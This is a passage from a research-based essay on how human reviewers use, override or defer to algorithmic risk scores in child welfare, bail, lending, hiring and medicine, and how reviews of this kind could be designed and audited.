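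A smaller gap does not prove that workers used contextual information well, because careless overrides would also shrink it. Suppose that workers had followed the tool in 60% of calls and had investigated a random 57% of families in the rest. They would have investigated about 62% of calls involving Black children (0.6 × 66% + 0.4 × 57%) and 53% of the others (0.6 × 51% + 0.4 × 57%), which are the rates in the table. The evidence that workers did not choose at random comes from the software fault, not the racial gap. Their investigations of calls with understated scores led to services unusually often.

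### Advisers at Georgia State University

College advisers can ask for contextual information, whereas child welfare workers mostly receive it from other people. At Georgia State University, software warned advisers about students at risk of failing, and the advisers then met those students to decide what help to offer. Schechtman and colleagues analysed records from a trial in which 520 students received this intensive advice and 517 received the usual kind. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the first group and recorded what they did in each by choosing from a list of 20 actions.

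One student explained that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, so the adviser found suitable courses in nearby buildings. Schechtman and colleagues call an action like this *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions:

- The action improves the student's results.
- The adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked.
- It helps this student more than it would help an otherwise similar student without those circumstances.

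The researchers couldn't observe all of this directly, so they tested whether an adviser's action was associated with a student's later grades or continued enrolment, among students who looked alike in the university's data. Five kinds of action showed such an association. Because advisers used some of these often, the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used contextual information to target two out of three actions. Advisers' written comments about money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances support this interpretation.

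Passing the test shows only that targeting is plausible. If an adviser recommended tutoring to students at random and tutoring raised grades, tutoring would still pass. A helpful action can also look harmful, because advisers offer it to students whose problems do not appear in the data. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of such records can identify expert targeting without further assumptions. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 tests will also give a false positive by chance.

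The university could not supply the warnings that advisers had seen, so the study can show whether advisers gathered and used contextual information, but not whether a warning reduced their attention to it or how they combined the two. The wider trial can't show this either. Students in the intensive programme were more likely to graduate, but they had more meetings and closer planning as well as the warning system. Of the 11 universities that tried the programme, only Georgia State found significant benefits.

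### Where officials almost never change the result

VioGén, a system run by Spain's Interior Ministry, estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. A police officer answers standard questions about the case, and the system assigns a risk level that determines what protection the police provide. The officer can raise that level. According to a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases.

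Clerks in Polish job centres changed results even less often. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. A clerk conducted the interview and could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed it in fewer than one case in 100.

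These rates alone don't show that officials failed. Suppose one Spanish case in ten includes an important fact that the questions miss, and half of those facts are strong enough to change the risk level. An ideal officer would then keep 95% of the results, as the real officers did. The same defense of the Polish rate would work only if hardly anyone had circumstances that both escaped a short questionnaire and called for a different kind of help. That is much less plausible, but the rate still doesn't show whether clerks failed to ask, ignored the answers or feared the consequences of a change.

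Officials can also influence these systems without overriding them. The officer or clerk enters the answers, and many answers involve judgement. A clerk who thinks a profile is wrong might change an answer until the system produces a profile the clerk thinks is better. An agency that counts only formal overrides would record this as agreement.

### Why the workplaces differ

Officials in Douglas County formed a view before they saw the score, which probably helped them resist it. But timing can't be the whole explanation. Admissions officers had the score beside the application, and which score they saw made little detectable difference. Spanish officers and Polish clerks rarely departed from the system's result, even though they had dealt with the case before the system gave it. The deciding factor may be whether people have already reached a conclusion. The Douglas County teams had discussed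 what to do, whereas a Polish clerk at the end of the interview had only entered answers.

Scores had little influence in two counties where teams spent little time on each report. The Douglas County teams took only 12 minutes over a report, and teams in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had no more than 15 on average. Experiments have found that people catch fewer of an algorithm's errors when they have less time, so heavy caseloads could make officials rely more on scores. But both counties decided in groups, where members have to give one another reasons, while a busy clerk working alone can accept a result without giving any. Haim and Vaithianathan think that group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern.

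Departing from the algorithm is also easier in some workplaces than in others. An admissions officer can disregard a score without overriding anything, because the university does not use it as a cut-off. In Spain and Poland, the system's result stood unless an official changed it, and officials could be blamed for changing it. The bail judges whom Albright studied responded to new recommendations even though the underlying scores stayed the same, so a default can influence officials without giving them new information about the case. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score", but this seems to have been unusual.

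The software fault in Allegheny County allows a partial test of this explanation. It hid the label on 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it. Workers could reject those calls without a supervisor's approval, but they investigated them at about the same rate as calls with the label. This suggests that the need for approval had little effect. However, the calls with hidden labels may have been more serious, which would have concealed any effect, and the 41 wrongly labelled calls are weak evidence that there was one.

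Haim and Vaithianathan describe two options for an agency that wants its staff to use a score. It can leave staff free to ignore the score, in which case the tool may change very little. Or it can make the score harder to ignore, for instance by requiring written reasons for rejecting a report scored as high-risk, but this gives more influence to a score that doesn't take the current allegation into account. Having to give reasons might encourage careful thought, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than disagreeing.

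The content of the score may explain more than any of these differences in procedure. The child welfare tools summarise a family's past, while workers have to decide whether a new report describes a child in danger. Workers therefore have relevant contextual information in nearly every case, and good reason to treat the score as background. The admissions scores predicted what the university itself would probably decide, so experienced officers learned little from them. VioGén and the Polish system used answers about the person's present situation. An official who had just supplied those answers may have felt, sometimes correctly, that the result already took account of everything worth knowing.

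These workplaces differ in too many ways for comparing them to settle the question. A better test would keep the staff, the meeting and the rules the same and change only what the score covers. Eiermann and colleagues raise the possibility that newer AI tools could read the written allegations. If Douglas County's teams began to follow a score that included the new report, that would suggest they had disregarded the old score because of what it left out. If they still dismissed the score, their habit of deciding first would be the more likely reason.

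## Whether adding context makes decisions better

The child welfare teams in Douglas County usually kept their own decision when a score disagreed with it, but the researchers did not check which of those decisions turned out well. Seventy years of research on prediction suggest that many did not, because people who adjust a sound score for context usually predict worse than the score alone, even when some of what they know is relevant. If so, requiring reviewers to consider everything could do the most harm where they take that duty most seriously.

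### How few mistakes it takes

The loan example shows how this can happen. Of 100 applicants with a score of 30%, 24 have contracts for new jobs, and an officer who lends only to those 24 earns the bank the profit on about four repaid loans. The other 76 applicants default at a rate of about 35.5%. Since a default costs 5.7 times the profit on a repaid loan, lending to one of them loses money on average:

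0.355 × 5.7 − 0.645 ≈ 1.4 times the profit on a repaid loan

If the officer also lends to three of the 76 because they came across well at interview, those three bad overrides cancel out the entire gain from the 24 good ones.

An officer can also make a risk estimate less accurate by adjusting it too far in the right direction. If an officer lowers the estimate for a group of applicants by ten percentage points, the squared error falls only if the group's true default rate is more than five points below the score. Suppose the officer lowers the estimate for some borrowers from 30% to 20%, and 26% of them default. The officer was right that these borrowers were safer than the score implied, but the new estimate is six points too low, while the score was only four points too high.

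The objection can therefore apply even when reviewers know something useful, because they can lose accuracy by reacting to too many facts or by reacting too strongly to the relevant ones.

### From Meehl to the meta-analyses

Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared a formula's predictions with a professional's judgement. He reported that the formula did about as well or better in all but one. In 1996, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 such studies, and the formula was almost always equal or better.

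Most of these studies compared a formula with a person working alone, whereas a reviewer sees the algorithm's score. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study closer to the reviewer's situation. A formula for detecting progressive brain damage from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians with the same test results were right in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answers, they were right in 75%, which was still less accurate than accepting the formula's answer every time.

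In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a full meta-analysis of the 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview. This complicates the case for a duty to consider context, because a loan officer might first hear about an applicant's new job in an interview but also forms impressions there that predict nothing.

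*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of employees and students. In each, a formula and experts had predicted how well the same kinds of people would do. The figures below are correlations between prediction and result, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Result predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
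|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For a firm that hires three in ten applicants, the gap in job performance would cut the improvement from its selection methods by about a quarter. There is less evidence for this than the table suggests, because only nine samples concern job performance. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit one sample too closely, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five results, though judgement did no better than the formula on any of the five. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted success much better than the formula did.

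In most of these studies, the experts and the formula had much the same data, so one could argue that the studies test how well people combine facts, not whether they benefit from facts a formula lacks. But in many of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues used, the experts had more information about the applicants than the formula used, and they still usually predicted less well.

### Why the extra knowledge doesn't pay

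Psychologists explain this with the *lens model*, which splits a person's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best formula for the recorded facts. *G* measures how closely the person's usual weights match that formula, and *R*ₛ measures how consistently the person applies those weights. *C* measures any insight beyond the formula.

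Suppose the best formula has an accuracy of 0.44, and an expert scores 0.8 on both matching and consistency. Without extra insight, the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.28. The two 0.8s are invented, but they are enough to produce the whole gap between experts and formulas in predicting job performance. To be as accurate as the formula, the expert would need a *C* of about 0.29. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which *C* is usually zero or very small.

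The same research also found that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert does. The formula reproduces the expert's habits, including the bad ones, but applies them consistently. When an expert departs from those habits, for example by giving one applicant's interview extra weight, the change more often adds random error than improves the prediction.

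This is strong evidence against free adjustment, but we can learn little from it about rare, decisive facts. A reviewer who catches two mistaken identities a year would barely change a correlation calculated over hundreds of ordinary cases. The results in the table above are therefore compatible with Meehl's broken-leg example. But people who are allowed to look for such exceptions tend to find too many.

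### Outcomes that nobody sees

Studies of real decisions cannot observe what would have happened under the opposite decision, a problem that laboratory studies avoid. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on release only if a judge releases them. If a judge jails someone whom an algorithm recommended releasing, researchers therefore cannot tell whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

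Researchers can't reliably infer how a jailed defendant would have behaved from similar defendants who were released. Suppose a man with a low risk score threatens a witness in the courtroom, and the judge jails him because of the threat. Other men with that score were released and behaved well, but they had made no threats. A researcher who assumes the jailed man would have behaved as they did will count a good decision as an error.

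Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem using bail cases from New York City, where judges see similar cases but release very different shares of defendants. The researchers started with defendants released by lenient judges, because their later conduct was on record. They had an algorithm choose which of these defendants to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, then compared the remaining crime with the crime under the stricter judge. This comparison works only if strict judges are no better than lenient ones at spotting dangers that aren't reflected in the algorithm's data.

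In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did would have cut crime by up to about a quarter, or it could have reduced the number in jail by about 42% without increasing crime. The algorithm had only the records, while the judges could also see the defendants and hear from lawyers. After training a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, the researchers concluded that judges were treating noise as a signal. But no judge saw either algorithm, so the study compares judges with an algorithm without testing what happens when they override one.

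*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms as they introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or lowest group, and the firms encouraged them to use this result but let them override it (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overrode the test hired employees who left sooner.

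The managers had information from meeting the applicants that the test lacked, so their position was closer to the loan officer's. But nobody could observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Length of stay is also only part of what a firm wants, and a manager might sensibly prefer an excellent worker for a year to a poor one for three. Hoffman and colleagues' explanation was that managers often make exceptions because of bias or mistakes. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, so they may also have rated applicants who could start soon more highly than the test did.

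### Judges who beat the algorithm

The most direct evidence on overrides comes from bail judges in a large city on the American east coast. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrests, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from the officer who prepared it.

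Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Some of these overrides may only mean that a judge accepts more risk than the algorithm's designers did. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the algorithm released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm will match it on this measure, so any difference in results comes from ranking defendants differently.

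The researchers still needed to know how the defendants chosen for release by the algorithm would have behaved, including those whom judges had detained. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could look at how the rate of trouble changed as judges released more people. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 12% of those released get into trouble. Another releases 90%, and 14% get into trouble. If the trend continues, the rate would be 16% for a judge who released them all, as the algorithm would.

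This estimate depends on extending the trend correctly. If the researchers hadn't extended it, they would have had to assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They got similar results when they drew the trend in other ways.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

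The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the possibility that they had other goals is a weaker defense of their decisions than it would be in most courts. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime.

However, the judges in this court had little context. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The study shows what most judges do with a page of extra facts, but not what they would do after a proper conversation with the defendant.

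### What the better judges did differently

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked similar in the data, but they differed in how they used the facts that the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from the recorded facts, the skilled judges did better than their model and the unskilled judges did worse than theirs. The unskilled judges had the same trouble as the experts in the lens model, while *C* was evidently not zero for the skilled judges.

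The unskilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, but misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey about setting money bail, they ranked demographic factors such as race higher than the skilled judges did, while the skilled judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

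The average therefore doesn't show that people can't use context. But a court would struggle to act on the difference between the two groups. They had similar experience, politics and demographics, and the only notable difference was that fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to show which group a judge belonged to.

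The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines on irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and many doctors' choices were no better than random. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they knew more.

Following the algorithm more closely also doesn't guarantee better results. Judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, but *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that misconduct changed little. If every override of a detention recommendation had been a mistake, misconduct should have fallen more clearly when judges made fewer overrides.

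### People and AI together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision.

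Adding a person tends to make decisions worse in cases like that of a bank with an accurate score. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and AI has improved enormously since then, so this is probably now true of more tasks. But an accurate AI can still lack relevant information. In the house-price experiment with photographs, adding people helped even though the AI had good data, because the photographs gave them information the AI didn't have.

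In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), 292 participants made predictions with recommendations from an algorithm or another person. Some could adjust the recommendation, and others had to accept it. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust it. But Lee and colleagues note that they were less likely to intervene when its recommendation was among the least accurate. Human review may therefore make people more willing to use an algorithm while making its results worse.

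These participants had no patient to examine or contract to read. Professionals who do can add useful information to a score. In a study by Alur and colleagues, emergency physicians did so even for patients scoring just above and just below the threshold at which guidelines recommend hospital admission, where it matters most. But overall they were not clearly better than the score. A hospital could benefit from using their judgement for some patients and the score alone for others, but physicians' extra knowledge isn't enough to justify letting them adjust every score.

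### When accuracy is not the only aim

An override can be right even if it makes predictions worse. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The study found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and over time they used the scores less. The expected gains in public safety did not appear.

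This leniency would be an error if the only aim were to prevent reoffending, since young people reoffend more often and the score already took age into account. But courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame people less. On that view, the judges understood the score and chose not to punish people for being young. Measuring their decisions only by reoffending would make this difference in purpose look like poor prediction, so Angelova and colleagues warn that their method doesn't transfer easily to sentencing or college admissions.

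Anyone who makes a poor prediction can use this defence, claiming afterwards to have been pursuing another aim, and an outsider usually can't tell whether that is true. The defence is convincing in Virginia because the leniency followed a pattern that the law recognises. The hiring managers would find it harder to name a legitimate aim that their exceptions served.

Discretion to consider context doesn't reliably make decisions fairer either, since its effect depends on who uses it and what they notice. Albright found that in Kentucky, recommendations of lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Judges differed in how often they followed the recommendations, which contributed to the gap. People with the same score can differ in ways that matter for bail, so the gap alone doesn't prove that each harsher decision was unjustified. In Allegheny County,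 however, child welfare workers' discretion produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have.

Two requirements of fairness also conflict. Green describes how officials such as judges and social workers must treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances, and how doing more of one means doing less of the other. If a loan officer lends to a widower because of his sad story, another applicant with the same score and story who kept it to herself may fairly complain.

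### What this means for a duty to consider everything

The research gives little reason to stop reviewers from reading a file, because the damage comes from the adjustments they make afterwards. A reviewer could read everything relevant and leave the score alone unless a fact is strong enough to change the decision by a clear margin. A new contract would qualify if it is probably genuine and such contracts are much more common among people who repay, but a good impression at interview would not. This reviewer would satisfy the European guidelines, which require people to consider relevant data but not to adjust for all of it.

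Override rates would not distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, since the best and worst bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. A bank would have to check the results of its loan officers' overrides, which it can do only when the override led to a loan. Officers who are too harsh will therefore be harder to catch than officers who are too generous.

The strength of the objection depends on the purpose of the decision. If the law gives a judge one measurable aim, as it did for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, anyone who wants judges to consider more context needs evidence that the typical judge predicts better with it, and most of the available evidence suggests the opposite. But a sentencing judge can't leave the decision to a score that predicts reoffending, however accurate, because the score doesn't measure how much punishment a 19-year-old deserves.

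## Ways to organise the review, and the case for oversight by institutions

A bank that keeps human reviewers must decide when they see the score, what the screen shows them about it, and who combines it with the rest of the file. Researchers have tested most of these options, and nearly all improve some decisions and worsen others. The best choice therefore depends on how accurate the score is and how often the reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't.

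### Making people think before they see the score

Judge-first review belongs to a family of designs called *cognitive forcing*, which stop people from accepting advice before they have thought about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of these designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

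When the AI was wrong, people given immediate suggestions followed them 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed the wrong suggestions 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. That is a large improvement, but people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. Across all the meals, accuracy was 57% with the forcing designs and 56% with immediate suggestions, so people using the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which thinking first makes people rely less on good advice as well as bad.

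The designs also helped some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A bank can't assume that all its loan officers enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations.

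In the first of two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. In the last case, an AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Everyone read the testimony before seeing the assessment, but only half had to record a judgement before seeing it. The others judged less accurately, so having read the evidence did not protect them from a wrong assessment. The experiment is weaker evidence that judging first protects the final decision, because the AI could not yet have influenced the people who judged first when they recorded their judgements.

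Some professionals hardly change their minds after seeing an AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answers took no longer than those who saw them at the outset, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This is worrying, because a disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so resisting it made their answers less accurate, although the group that saw its answers at the outset did only marginally better.

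Pathologists were more willing to revise their first judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's figure and could change their estimate. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether or not this made them more accurate, and they moved further under time pressure. A loan officer who correctly estimated a 12.5% chance of default, then saw a score of 30% and moved halfway, would end up at about 21% and refuse the loan. Recording the first estimate doesn't prevent this, but it leaves evidence that the officer's judgement changed.

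With language models, the order can also affect the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 American doctors who worked with a customised GPT-4, a model now far behind the best. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI-first group scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first added a minute and a half per case among doctors who followed the instructions.

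The doctors who answered first also typed their answers into the system. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently repeating the doctors' answers, so its agreement was poor evidence that they were right. An organisation that wants a second opinion from a model should withhold the first opinion from it.

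*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing still centres on the machine's recommendation, because the explanations cover only the option that the machine chose. The alternative is to help people examine the possibilities they are considering. A loan officer might see the evidence for repayment beside the evidence for default, with no recommendation. But this wouldn't help the officer weigh information that the system lacks, such as a contract that nobody has entered into it.

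### Telling reviewers what the algorithm cannot see

Reviewers often don't know what a score already reflects, and an obvious remedy is to tell them. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 people to predict house prices from eight facts and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of the facts (the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials and the type of heating). One group heard nothing about this, a second learned it only at the start, and a third learned it at the start and also saw the missing facts highlighted for every house.

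Constant reminders changed how people reached their answers. Experienced house-hunters, who otherwise tended to disregard the model, combined its prediction with the facts it lacked. One explained that the model was presumably assuming an average number of bathrooms, so the price should go up or down from there, which is close to the correct method. Yet the reminders did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because people had already learned to use the missing facts. All three groups had practised on 12 houses and seen the true prices, and all beat the model. The number of bathrooms was also hard to overlook among only eight facts.

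A single warning at the start made less experienced participants less accurate. Such a warning can mislead. Heating, for example, predicts price well by itself, but adding it would have raised the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the facts already in the model carried most of the same information. During practice, less experienced participants who knew the model lacked heating tried to use it anyway, and stopped only after seeing the true prices. A loan officer who learns that a score omits rent payments could make the same mistake and would not find out for years.

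Giving reviewers a list of the algorithm's inputs still takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. It would have corrected the Douglas County workers who thought their score included parents' criminal records, and a similar list reduced errors in the demand-forecasting experiment. Listing the inputs is different from showing the algorithm's calculations, which made people worse at noticing flats with odd layouts. The most useful list would probably include the facts the algorithm lacks that still matter once the reviewer knows the score.

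### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a second algorithm to decide whether to show a person the first algorithm's score. Each participant first predicted the chance that a defendant would miss court or commit a crime before trial. If the second algorithm calculated that the score was likely to be closer to the truth than that prediction, the participant saw the score and could revise. Otherwise, the prediction stood. The second algorithm was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by other people about defendants whose later conduct was known.

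In the experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so perfect predictions would score 1. A prediction above 30% counts as high-risk.

| When people saw the score | Accuracy | Well-behaved defendants rated high-risk | Other defendants rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
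| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after their own prediction | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the second algorithm chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice beat ordinary judge-first review and came close to the score alone (about 0.80). The method in the last row would require knowledge of the future, but it shows how much better selection could work. But selective advice also led people to rate as low-risk more of the defendants who went on to cause trouble. A court might accept this if it cared more about avoiding needless detention than about preventing new crimes.

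People also gave the advice more weight when they saw it less often, moving about 81% of the way to the score under the selective system, compared with 32% when they always saw it. Participants who always saw the score also almost stopped predicting zero, a value the score never took. People without advice predicted zero in about a tenth of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their other predictions. Noti and Chen conclude that people had learned to imitate the score, including its weaknesses.

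This approach handles contextual information badly. If an officer has read the new contract and estimates 12%, the second algorithm registers only that 12% is far below the score of 30%. It may classify the estimate as another guess that is too low, and display the score just when the officer should resist it. The approach also needs records of people's unaided predictions and of the outcomes, which a bank doesn't have for applicants it refused.

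### Leaving the combination to a formula

Reviewers who notice relevant facts but combine them badly could leave the combining to a formula. The officer would record whether the applicant has a genuine contract for a better-paid job, and the formula would lower the score if there is one and raise it if there isn't. About 35.5% of applicants with a score of 30% but no such contract default, so the formula should raise their score by more than five points. It would always make this adjustment, which an officer may not think to make for a missing document.

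*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports a simpler version, in which doctors rated how confident they were that a scan showed a brain abnormality. For senior doctors, the formula was:

final score = 0.5 × AI's probability + 0.5 × doctor's confidence

For junior doctors, the AI's share was 0.7. Together, the AI and senior doctors were right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for the doctors alone and about 97% for the AI alone. The comparison used 100 cases, so these differences amount to about one case. The formula also gives a doctor's confidence the same weight whether or not the doctor has seen something the AI missed. Asking reviewers about particular facts would avoid this problem.

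But a formula can use only the facts that somebody thought to ask about. It has no points for a broken leg, so reviewers would still need the power to override it in the rare cases where such a fact is nearly decisive. There is also a legal risk that, if the officer only answers questions and the total decides the outcome, a regulator could reasonably call the decision solely automated, however carefully the officer answered.

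### Sending each case to a person or to the algorithm

Some researchers would avoid combining human and AI judgments in most cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, based on the experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI would handle the X-rays for which its confidence was high, and doctors would read the rest. The doctors would see the AI's output only when they were unsure.

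A bank could do something similar by deciding automatically on very high and very low scores. But those scores can be based on wrong facts. An applicant whose score is 70% because of someone else's debt would never reach an officer. The bank could partly solve this by asking every applicant whether anything important has changed or looks wrong, and having an officer review the applications of those who say yes.

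The automatic decisions would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR in the EU, though British law is now more permissive. In either place, an applicant with a decisive fact might have to complain before anyone considered it.

### How an auditor could tell whether reviewers consider context

An auditor who learns that officers agreed with 95% of recommendations can't tell whether they considered anything else, since agreeing with a good score may be right. Guo and colleagues offer a more informative measure. Suppose officers working alone make the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, and the score does so in 80. Someone who chose between them as well as the evidence allowed would be right in 90. If officers who see the score are right in 82, they have achieved a fifth of the possible gain:

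(82 − 80) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.2

Another group of officers could override the score just as often with no benefit. The calculation requires the judgement each officer made before seeing the score, which is another reason to record that judgement. It also requires outcomes, so a bank could use it for only part of its business. Experiments with prepared files don't have this limitation.

One such test changes the context but keeps the score the same. The auditor takes an old file with a score of 30%, makes one version with the new contract and one without it, and gives each to 50 officers chosen at random. Suppose 60% lend with the contract and 30% without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 49, so the contract clearly affects their decisions. If the rates were the same, the auditor could use a log of the documents officers opened to help determine whether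 they hadn't looked at the contract or had looked at it but not used it.

The officers should also estimate the chance of default, since lending rates don't show whether they gave the contract the right weight. The auditor should compare these estimates as odds. A contract that cuts the odds of default to a third lowers a 30% estimate by 17.5 points but a 6% estimate by only four, so a small change in percentage points may be right. Another version of the file could mention that the applicant restores radios, which should make no difference. To learn whether the score itself makes officers neglect the contract, the auditor would also need to test the files with and without the contract after removing the score.

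The other test changes the score but keeps the case the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

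An auditor should plant a false score only in a file that contains evidence against it that officers could find, such as a recent default that the algorithm supposedly missed. Otherwise, officers who follow the score are only trusting a number that is usually reliable. Agudo and colleagues used testimony that other people had already rated for how strongly it suggested guilt or innocence, so they knew which verdict the evidence supported. Experienced officers could rate loan files in the same way. Auditors should use old or invented cases, because a false score on a live application could lead to someone being wrongly refused a loan.

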